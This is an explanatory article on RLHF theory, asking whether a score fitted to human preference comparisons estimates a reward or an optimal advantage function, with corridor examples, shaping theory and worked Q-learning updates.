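# When a reward learned from human preferences is really an optimal advantage function

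## Rewards, advantages and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a chatbot, towards a goal that is hard to write down as a number. People compare pairs of short samples of the agent's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A program uses these choices to fit a function that scores each step of behaviour, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect high scores. Researchers nearly always call this function a reward function because it takes the place of the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

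Whether the fitted scores are rewards depends on how people chose between samples. If a person adds up the good and bad things that happen in each sample and picks the larger total, the scores do estimate rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argued in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people instead judge how well the agent acted compared with the best it could have done, the same fitting procedure estimates the optimal advantage.

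### States, values and advantages

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, a system that moves from one situation to the next depending on what the agent does. The terms are these:

- A state, $s$, is the situation the agent is in, for instance its position on a board.
- An action, $a$, is one of the moves open to the agent in that state. Transitions are deterministic if each action in each state has only one possible next state, and random otherwise.
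- A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.
- A reward, $r$, is the number the agent receives for a single step.
- The discount factor, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards: one that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting.
- $V^*(s)$, the optimal value of a state, is the expected return (the sum of all rewards still to come, after any discounting) from $s$ onwards under the best possible policy.
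- $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the best policy afterwards.
- $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, the optimal advantage, is what the agent loses in expected return by taking $a$. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

Reward and value are easy to confuse. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* defines the value of a state as the reward expected to follow it, so a state that gives no immediate reward can still have a high value.

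As an example, suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a goal beyond cell 3. If it steps left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays where it is. Each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting, until the agent reaches the goal, an absorbing state where it stays forever and receives zero. The best policy is therefore the one that reaches the goal fastest. Sutton and Barto use the same reward scheme for a car that has to get up a hill.

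| Cell | $V^*$ | $Q^*$ of right | $A^*$ of right | $Q^*$ of left | $A^*$ of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

The values count the steps to the goal. Going left from cell 2 uses one step and leaves the agent three steps away, for a total of four instead of two, so its advantage is −2. Bumping into the wall wastes one step, so its advantage is −1. The reward is −1 for all six moves, so the reward of a single step doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones in this corridor, but the advantage does.

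### Fitting a score to comparisons

Most later work takes the usual two-stage method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. In the abstract, they write that their approach "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it".

The first stage learns the goal from human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of the agent, each clip one to two seconds long. For each pair, they chose the better clip, marked the two as equally good, or said that they could not compare them. Pairs they could not compare were dropped from the data. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Each clip shows a segment, $\sigma$, which is a short sequence of states (or, in these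 experiments, the agent's observations) and the actions taken in them.

Let $g(s,a)$ be the score that the program gives to one step, and $G(\sigma)$ the sum of those scores over a segment. The program turns the two totals into a probability that a person prefers the first segment:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{G(\sigma_1)}}{e^{G(\sigma_1)} + e^{G(\sigma_2)}} = \text{logistic}\big(G(\sigma_1) - G(\sigma_2)\big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

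Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{G(\sigma_1)}$ gives the second form. When the totals are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 0 or 1 as the gap widens. This is called the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

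Fitting means adjusting $g$ until these probabilities match the recorded choices, and the usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(g) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)} \big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\big]$$

The label $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the person chose the first segment, a program that gave that choice a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on the pair, and a program that gave it 0.98 has a loss of about 0.02. If the person had chosen the second segment, the program that gave the first segment 0.98 would have a loss of about 4. Minimising the loss is the same as making the recorded choices as likely as possible.

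The formula depends only on the difference between the two segments' total scores, so adding a constant to the score of every step doesn't change the prediction when the segments have equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the fitted scores to a mean of zero before using them. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes no matter how obvious the comparison is.

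In the second stage, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the sum of $g$ over time, as if $g$ were the task's reward. In the 2017 experiments, both stages ran at the same time. The agent produced new clips, people compared some of them, and each new batch of comparisons changed the scores the agent was training on.

This method is still in use. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents the logistic of summed predicted reward, with the cross-entropy loss, as the standard framework. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies it to self-driving cars. Annotators see two driving sequences and choose the more ethically appropriate one, and the paper fits a score to their answers using the same formula and loss. Both papers call the result a reward model.

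### Two models of what people compare

The formula above doesn't specify what the scores represent. To give them a meaning, researchers assume that the person has in mind a reward function, hidden from the program, and that the person's choice depends on a particular total computed from it. A preference model is a rule that links this hidden reward to the probability of a choice. Two preference models matter most here.

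The first uses the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards received within the segment:

$$P_{\text{partial return}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big)$$

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) call this the most common preference model. Christiano and colleagues assumed it, and so does nearly everyone who calls the fitted function a reward.

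Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the second. It uses the regret of a segment, which is the negated sum of the optimal advantages of its actions:

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} A^* - \sum_{\sigma_2} A^*\Big) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

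A segment made up only of best actions has a regret of zero, and every mistake adds to it.

In the corridor, one agent walks from cell 1 to cell 3 (1→2→3) and another walks from cell 3 to cell 1 (3→2→1). Each receives −1 on both of its steps, so both partial returns are −2 and the partial return model gives a probability of 0.5 that a person prefers the first segment. The first agent makes no mistakes and has a regret of 0. The second makes two, each with an advantage of −2, and has a regret of 4. The regret model therefore gives a probability of logistic(4), or about 0.98, that a person prefers the first segment. Knox and colleagues drew a very similar pair of segments on a grid, with the same partial returns and regrets, and suspected that their readers would agree with the regret model. Data they collected from 50 people also fitted that model somewhat better.

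The probability of 0.98 depends on the size of the rewards. If each step had a reward of −2 instead of −1, all the advantages would double and the probability would exceed 0.999. Both models have an implicit temperature that sets how consistently people choose. The formulas leave it out because scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature.

A second example from the 2022 paper involves two cars moving at high speed near a brick wall. One car is heading for the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. The other escapes an imminent crash with a scrape, for which it receives a small penalty. The doomed car has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened to it yet. The car that escaped has the lower regret because it did as well as possible from where it started.

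Knox and colleagues point out that the two models give identical probabilities if transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. For example, an agent in cell 3 of the corridor might step to the goal and stay there for two more steps, for a partial return of −1 and a regret of 0. Or it might go left, come back and then enter the goal, for a partial return of −3 and a regret of 2. The difference is 2 on either measure, so both models give a probability of about 0.88 that the direct route is preferred. With deterministic transitions, the models can disagree only if segments stop before the outcome is settled or start in different places, and short video clips commonly do both. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the agent to a chosen state, so their clips generally started from different ones, and they conceded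 that this made the comparisons harder to interpret.

### Regret when chance plays a part

For deterministic transitions there is a second way to write regret, and it shows what partial return leaves out. Taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ leads with certainty to $s_{t+1}$, so that, without discounting, $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. The regret of a single step is then $V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})$. In the sum over a segment, the value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. What remains is

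$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

For 3→2→1 this gives −1 − (−2 − 3) = 4, and for 1→2→3 it gives −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0, as before. The three terms are the partial return, the value of the state where the segment starts and the value of the state where it ends. A person who judges by partial return ignores the two state values. With discounting, the same cancellation works once each term is multiplied by its power of $\gamma$.

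The shortcut formula fails when transitions are random, because it counts luck as part of the regret. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that always brings 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to bring a win or a loss of 10, after which the task ends. If the win is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is the best action, so $V^*$ is 0.5. An agent that gambles and loses then gets a regret of 0.5 − (−10) = 10.5, while an agent that wrongly plays safe gets only 0.5. If the win is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so playing safe is best and $V^*$ is 0. An agent that gambles and wins then gets a regret of −9, which is lower than the 0 for playing safe.

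The remedy is to remove the luck from each step, which is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what it was worth on average, $[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})] - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$. Adding this to the one-step regret leaves $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$, which is $-A^*(s_t,a_t)$. The gamble with a win of 11 now has a regret of 0 whether the agent wins or loses, and the safe choice has a regret of 0.5. The general definition of regret therefore uses advantages, so that it measures the quality of decisions rather than outcomes.

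People may care about outcomes, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the shortcut, with its sign reversed, as a separate preference model called change in expected return. It matches the regret model when transitions are deterministic. They illustrate the difference between the two models with a delivery vehicle that enters a tunnel and comes out of another one chosen at random, possibly under a sheep, which loses it 50 points and ends the episode. Change in expected return predicts a preference for the trip that ended well, while regret predicts a preference for the trip on which the vehicle made the right decisions.

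### One formula for both models

Each preference model sums a per-step number over each segment and passes the difference between two segments' sums through the logistic function. Knox and colleagues (2023) therefore write both models as the formula above, with $G(\sigma)$ as the sum of $g$. The $g$ that best explains people's choices is the reward if they choose by partial return and the optimal advantage if they choose by regret. Either way, the comparisons look the same in the database, the loss is the same, and the same code can fit $g$.

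The method in the 2022 paper assumes regret but still learns a reward. It treats the reward as the unknown, computes the advantages that follow from it and uses those in the loss. This takes a lot of computation, because the optimal values change whenever the estimated reward does, so in principle the program must solve the task again at every update. Knox and colleagues avoided this on a small grid by approximating the optimal values from a set of policies prepared in advance.

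Once $g$ is fitted, an agent can use it as a reward, as in the second stage of the usual recipe, or act greedily on it, choosing the highest-scoring action in each state with no further learning. In the corridor, an agent acting greedily on the exact advantages moves right from every cell. The exact rewards give it no direction, since every move scores −1, so it would have to learn from the accumulated total that the penalties stop at the goal.

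## The view that the learned function is a reward

Most people who run reinforcement learning on $g$ do so because they think it estimates a reward. Christiano and colleagues were thinking of tasks like scrambling an egg, where a programmer would struggle to write down a reward but anyone can recognise a good result.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" says that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one segment of behavior to another whenever the first segment's rewards add up to more. If such a function exists, an agent that learns from the person's choices should score highly on it. The paper tests this on tasks that already have a reward, hiding it from the agent and measuring how much of it the agent collects. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents that could see the true reward.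 Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, and on Qbert the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The method also worked on a task with no existing reward, teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

In some of these runs, a program answered the comparisons by always choosing the segment with the higher true reward, so the partial return model held by construction. Only the runs with human raters provide evidence about how people choose. They show that $g$ works well when used as a reward, but they don't establish that it is a reward.

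Recent work still calls the learned function a reward, as work in 2017 did. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting human preferences to train a reward model, and optimising the language model against the reward model's ratings. He warns that this reward is "at best a proxy objective". Outside language models, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* finds that most methods only add ways to use fewer comparisons or improve policy learning. It proposes a new loss to replace cross-entropy and counts a reward function as aligned with a person if the trajectory they prefer in each pair gets the higher return.

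### A reward should survive a change in the environment

The best argument for wanting the learned function to be a reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, probably makes a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. If the new environment has extra states, the reward only needs to be extended to cover them.

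The corridor shows how this works. Suppose someone swaps the two controls, so that pressing "right" now moves the agent left and pressing "left" moves it right. The reward is still −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. An agent that trains again on this reward finds that pressing "left" three times from cell 1 ends the penalties soonest, and it reaches the goal as before. The advantages from the old corridor are now wrong in every cell:

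| Cell | Stored $A^*$ of "right" | Stored $A^*$ of "left" | True $A^*$ of "right" after the swap | True $A^*$ of "left" after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

An agent acting greedily on the stored advantages presses "right" everywhere and ends up bumping into the wall in cell 1. Training again with the stored advantages as the reward doesn't help. Pressing "right" forever gives a total reward of 0, while going from cell 1 to the goal gives −1 − 2 − 2 = −5, so the best policy for this reward never reaches the goal.

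The stored numbers fail because each one depends on where the action used to lead. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, $A^*(s,a) = r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, where $s'$ is the state the action leads to. Pressing "right" in cell 2 used to lead to cell 3, which gave −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. It now leads to cell 1, which gives −1 − 3 + 2 = −2.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) made this argument in general form in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Potential-based shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state to a reward, leaves the best policies unchanged. So we can't use demonstrations of good behaviour to tell the true reward from its shaped versions, one of which is the optimal advantage. Fu and colleagues called the optimal advantage a "heavily *entangled*" reward, because its value for each action depends on what the best policy would do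 in the training environment. They called a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of transitions being considered.

They tested this on small random tasks with 16 states and four actions. When the learned score depended on both state and action, it was a shaped advantage, and a policy trained on it after they changed the transitions was only slightly better than random choice. A score that depended on the state alone recovered the true reward and transferred perfectly. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. When retrained on the state-only reward, the robot crawled forward on its two hind legs and scored 130 on average, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward. With the old policy copied over, it scored −59 and did not move forward.

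A reward is not always safe either. Suppose the corridor's reward were 1 for pressing "right" in cell 3 and 0 for everything else. With some discounting, this leads to the same behaviour as before. After the swap, the agent could press "right" in cell 3, collect the reward of 1, land in cell 2, press "left" to return, and repeat forever. A reward for being at the goal would not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on which button the agent presses.

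This is why Fu and colleagues' guarantee covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. It also requires that the environment link all its states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links joins them. The corridor meets this requirement because cell 1 leads to 1 or 2, cell 2 to 1 or 3, and cell 3 to 2 or the goal. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead states a condition on the rank of a matrix of transition probabilities. In effect, only a constant function of the state may keep the same expected value after every step.

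These learners worked from demonstrations. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) includes a test closer to RLHF, in a maze where the agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The experimenters fitted a reward to comparisons, trained a new policy on it in a maze with the wall moved, and scored the policy by the true reward. Policies trained this way averaged −5.0, while policies trained on the true reward averaged −6.6. Policies trained in the original maze run straight into the moved wall. The state-only method of Fu and colleagues did badly in the same experiment, scoring −22.7 in the new maze and −27.3 even in the original one. Their finding that the method transfers is therefore less secure than it looked in 2017.

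In the 2020 experiment, a program with access to the true reward supplied the comparisons. The result shows that a reward fitted to comparisons can transfer if the comparisons reflect reward, but it doesn't show that human comparisons do. Similarly, the transfer argument explains why a designer would want $g$ to be a reward, but not whether it is one. In 2023, Knox and colleagues also listed better generalisation under changed transitions as a motive for learning a reward, but they would learn it by assuming that the comparisons reflect regret and solving for the underlying reward.

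### The fit is simple and cheap

Solving for that underlying reward takes a lot of computation, which the partial return model avoids. Fitting $g$ is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of segments and doesn't require knowing the best policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who study several preference models and don't favour this one, still call it appealing for its "greater simplicity" and for the amount of research that builds on it.

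Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of a person's time, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, and that computing cost about $25. Writing a reward by hand takes effort too. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Those who received a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences adjusted them 44 times on average, and the others 50 times. The paper's argument for learning a reward model starts from this result.

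The alternatives also have drawbacks. The paper criticizes the regret-based method of Knox and colleagues for relying on a fixed set of policies to estimate values, and other methods for not learning a reward at all. Knox and colleagues concede that using regret to learn a reward for language models poses research challenges.

This is a good reason to use the simple fit, but it is little evidence of what the fit produces, because the same code produces an advantage function if people choose by regret.

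### Complete trajectories from the same start

A defender can also point to the case where the choice between partial return and regret makes no difference: deterministic transitions, and two segments that start in the same state, $s_0$, and run to the end of the task. The shortcut formula for regret shows why the models agree there. Both segments have the same starting value, and no reward follows the end, so $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ is zero for both. The difference in regret is

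$$\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) = \Big(V^*(s_0) - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big) - \Big(V^*(s_0) - \sum_{\sigma_1} r\Big) = \sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r$$

The regret model applies the logistic function to the left-hand side and the partial return model applies it to the right-hand side, so they predict the same probability. A person who judges decisions and a person who adds up rewards would therefore give the same answers, and the same reward would explain both.

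The same algebra shows how far the models differ in other cases. Let the gain of a segment be $V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$, the amount by which the agent's prospects improved. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) = \Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big) + \big(\text{gain}(\sigma_1) - \text{gain}(\sigma_2)\big)$$

The models agree whenever the two gains are equal. This happens when two complete trajectories start from the same state, and also when two unfinished segments share both their start and end states.

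Partial return and regret no longer agree when transitions are random. An agent that wins the gamble has a partial return of 11 and an agent that loses it has a partial return of −10, but both have a regret of zero.

Some earlier researchers asked people to compare whole trajectories, where the choice of preference model is harmless. Christiano and colleagues switched to short clips to save time, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. They found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, so they used the shortest clips that people could judge efficiently. With short clips, however, the choice of preference model can matter. Language models are usually trained on single responses to one prompt, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the differences between preference models effectively disappear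 in that case.

### What partial return leaves out

If the function learned from short clips is a reward, we need to explain why people would ignore where a segment starts and ends. The corridor segments 1→2→3 and 3→2→1 have equal partial returns, but the first has a gain of 2 and the second a gain of −2, so they differ only in the term that partial return leaves out. In 2022, Knox and colleagues pointed out that the same thing happens in any task with constant reward until the end, such as chess, go or football. A clip of a player blundering away a queen and a clip of a player winning one both have a partial return of zero if neither game ends within the clip.

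They also found a difficulty that would remain even if people did judge by partial return. If people always chose the segment with the higher total, they would rank winning the gamble above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the win was 11 or 9. But gambling is the best action when the win is 11 and playing safe is best when it is 9, so no number of comparisons would reveal which action to take. Under the logistic formula, people occasionally choose the segment with the lower total, and how often they do so would show which action is best. A person would choose the safe option over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000, so it would take a great many comparisons to tell the two apart.

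The 2017 experiments also hint that people consider more than what happens in the clip. In the racing game Enduro, random exploration rarely passes another car, so the standard algorithm struggled to learn from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues report that their raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and that the agent trained on their preferences did better than the one trained on the true reward. They described the raters as shaping the reward.

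The person's hidden reward need not be the game's score. Someone watching the corridor might award +1 for each cell moved toward the goal and −1 for each cell moved away. The two segments then total +2 and −2, and the partial return model gives a probability of logistic(4), or 0.98, the same as the regret model. Since nobody can observe the hidden reward, comparisons of these clips can't rule out that the person is using a reward like this one.

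To award points for progress, though, the person has to know which way the goal lies, which is the information that $V^*$ contributes to regret. Christiano and colleagues also fitted $g$ to observations and actions, so in the corridor $g$ would give the points for progress to pressing "right". If the controls are then swapped, an agent trained on this score can stand in cell 1, press "right" against the wall and collect +1 forever. A reward for progress can therefore explain the corridor comparison, but it doesn't transfer when the controls change.

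## The view that the learned function is an optimal advantage function

Knox and colleagues' 2022 data suggested that people judge short segments by regret, yet agents perform well when designers train them as if people judged by partial return. Their 2023 explanation is that if people judge by regret, the usual fit estimates the optimal advantage function, which makes a very good reward when designers mistakenly use it as one.

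### What the fit recovers

The loss and the code are the same whether $g$ stands for a reward or an advantage, so the comparisons alone determine which one the fit recovers.

Suppose a rater who judges by regret compares the corridor segments 1→2→3 and 3→2→1 many times. The rater picks 1→2→3 about 98% of the time. If $g$ equals the true reward, both segments total −2, the model predicts 50%, and the loss averages 0.69 per comparison. If $g$ equals the optimal advantage, the model predicts 98% and the average loss falls to 0.09. Minimising the loss will therefore move $g$ away from the true reward and towards the advantage, even if the designer calls $g$ a reward.

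The same holds in general. Over many comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the rates at which people actually choose. If people follow the regret model, this happens when

$$G(\sigma_1) - G(\sigma_2) = \sum_{\sigma_1} A^* - \sum_{\sigma_2} A^*$$

for every pair of segments. With segments of a single step, $g$ can then differ from $A^*$ only by a constant that is the same for every state and action. If people judge by partial return, the same reasoning makes $g$ equal to $r$ plus a constant. The constant makes no difference to an agent that acts greedily on $g$, but it can do real damage when an agent uses $g$ as a reward in a task that may end early.

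All of this depends on people judging by regret. Knox and colleagues think people rarely ignore where a segment starts, where it ends and how much luck it involved, but concede that the regret model "does not universally describe human preferences".

The table sets the three methods that follow consistently from their assumptions beside the mixed case that Knox and colleagues study.

| Method | How people judge | What the designer assumes | What the fit gives | How the agent gets its policy |
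|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual RLHF | Partial return | Partial return | An estimate of $r$ | Reinforcement learning |
| Knox and colleagues' 2022 method | Regret | Regret | An estimate of $r$, found by solving for a reward whose advantages match the choices | Reinforcement learning |
| Greedy choice | Regret | Regret | An estimate of $A^*$ | Picking the highest-scoring action |
| Mixed case | Regret | Partial return | An estimate of $A^*$ that the designer calls a reward | Reinforcement learning |

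### The zero-maximum theorem

Knox and colleagues prove that if the program has learned $A^*$ exactly and the designer uses it as a reward, the agent can still learn the best behaviour for the true reward. They start with a theorem about any reward $\tilde r$ whose highest value in every state is 0.

No step pays more than 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0, and the optimal value of every state is at most 0. But every state has some action that pays exactly 0. An agent that always takes such an action collects 0, so the optimal value of every state is also at least 0. It must therefore be 0 everywhere, and

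$$Q^*_{\tilde r}(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_{\tilde r}(s')\big] = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = \tilde r(s,a)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states $s'$ that the action might lead to. The long-run value of an action is the same as its immediate reward. An agent that looks only at the current step and takes the best-paying action therefore behaves optimally.

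The optimal advantage meets the theorem's condition by definition. When $A^*$ is the reward, the best policies are those that take only actions with an advantage of 0. They are also the best policies for the true reward, since such actions lose no expected return. Knox and colleagues call this result policy invariance.

In the corridor, an agent that trains on the advantages collects 0 if it walks straight to the goal. If it takes one step left from cell 2 and then walks to the goal, it collects −2 because it wasted two steps. After someone swapped the controls, the theorem still applied to the stored advantages, but they favoured whatever had been best in the old corridor.

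Policy invariance also explains why the success of Christiano and colleagues' agents doesn't show that $g$ is a reward. The agents would also have done well if $g$ were an accurate advantage function.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out every change to a reward that keeps the best policies the same in a given environment with discounting. A new reward $R_2$ keeps them if and only if there is some function of the state, $\Psi$, for which

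$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma \Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

in every state, with equality for the best actions and for no others. Setting $\Psi$ to zero everywhere gives the case of the optimal advantage: the new reward pays 0 on average for the best actions and less than 0 for the rest. The sizes of the negative numbers have no effect on which policy is best. If we replaced the corridor's −1, −2 and −2 with −5, −0.1 and −30, the best policy would still be to walk right.

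### The discount factor no longer matters

The discount factor multiplies zero in the equation for $Q^*_{\tilde r}$, so when $A^*$ is the reward, the best policies are the same whatever discount factor the designer uses in training. This is not true of rewards in general.

Suppose an agent can take 1 point now, which ends the task, or wait and collect 2 points one step later. Waiting is worth $2\gamma$, so it is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Suppose also that a person compares single steps of this task and judges them by partial return. The only reward in a one-step segment arrives immediately, so the person's discount factor has no effect on the comparisons. A designer could learn the three rewards (1 for taking the point, 0 for waiting and 2 for collecting) perfectly and still not know whether the person would want the agent to wait.

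If the person judges by regret, the advantages already account for the person's discount factor. For a person with $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting is worth 1.8, so taking the point has an advantage of −0.8 and waiting has an advantage of 0. An agent trained on these advantages will wait, whether its own discount factor is 0, 0.5 or 1. Knox and colleagues emphasize this point for language models, which developers train as though the discount factor were 0.

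### Shaping with the optimal value

Ng, Harada and Russell came close to this result in 1999 while studying which bonuses a designer can add to a reward to speed up learning without changing the best policy.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a set of lecture slides on their paper, Klassen gives an example of a bonus that goes wrong. A cyclist loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A move towards the goal now earns 2 points and a move away still loses 1, so the cyclist can earn 1 point per round trip forever by riding back and forth without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a similar result in 1998. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its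 starting point.

Ng and colleagues solved this by giving each state a potential, $\Phi(s)$, and making the bonus equal to the change in potential, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If the bicycle's positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now earns a bonus of −3. A round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

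To see why this leaves the best policy alone in every task, add up the bonuses along a whole trajectory:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The later potentials cancel, as the intermediate values did in the shortcut formula for regret, leaving only the potential of the starting state, $s_0$. Every trajectory from the same start loses the same amount, so the bonuses can't change how policies rank. Without discounting, the sum reduces to this term only if the trajectory ends in an absorbing state with a potential of 0.

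Ng and colleagues singled out $\Phi = V^*$ as an especially good potential. It automatically meets the condition on absorbing states, because no reward follows the end of a task. With this potential, the shaped reward for one step is $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, and its average over the possible next states is the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. In the corridor, bumping into the wall in cell 1 gets −1 − 3 + 3 = −1, and stepping left from cell 3 gets −1 − 2 + 1 = −2. Both values match the table of advantages.

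If transitions are random, the shaped reward for a step depends on which next state the agent reached, while $A^*$ does not. Skalse and colleagues showed that this difference doesn't change any $Q$-value, because a $Q$-value depends only on the average reward over the possible next states. So a designer who mistakes $A^*$ for a reward is in effect using the shaped reward that Ng and colleagues recommended. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, last updated in 2025, trace the mathematics back to a "transformation method" that Porteus published in 1975.

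Because $A^*$ is a shaped version of the true reward, a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$ has expected return $V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)$ under $A^*$, where $V^\pi$ is its expected return under the true reward. The policy therefore falls short of the best by the same amount under both rewards, so a nearly optimal policy for $A^*$ is also nearly optimal for the true reward. This requires the designer to train with the discount factor used to define $A^*$. With a different one, the best policies stay the same, but the ranking of the others can change.

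However, comparisons based on regret contain less information about the reward than comparisons based on partial return. *Reward Shaping* points out that potential-based shaping doesn't change the advantage function, so a person who judges by regret would give the same answers for every shaped version of a reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of partial return between segments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition, given unlimited data and errors that follow the logistic formula exactly.

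This makes it harder to learn a transferable reward from regret. Knox and colleagues' 2022 method solves for a reward whose advantages match people's choices, but many rewards meet this condition, including $A^*$ itself, and most would fail if the environment changed. The method needs a further restriction to identify the right one, such as Fu and colleagues' requirement that the reward depend only on the state.

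### Why learning gets easier

Ng and colleagues wrote that setting the potential to $V^*$ leaves "a particularly easy value function to learn", because it is zero everywhere. The corridor shows what this saves. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps an estimate of $Q^*$ for each action in each state. After a step, it moves the estimate for that step towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

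$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\eta = 1$ replaces the old estimate completely. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the agent updates all six moves once per sweep, always using the estimates from the previous sweep. With the true reward of −1 per step, the estimates develop like this (left, then right, in each cell):

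| Sweep | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| 2 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | −2, −1 |
| 3 | −3, −3 | −3, −2 | −3, −1 |
| 4 | −4, −3 | −4, −2 | −3, −1 |

After the first sweep, the agent's estimates favor neither direction in any cell. After the second, it has learned to go right in cell 3, and each further sweep teaches it the correct direction in one more cell. In a corridor of 100 cells, it would need 101 sweeps to choose correctly in cell 1. With $A^*$ as the reward, one sweep is enough for a corridor of any length, because the best estimate in the next state is already 0 and the update copies the advantage into the table.

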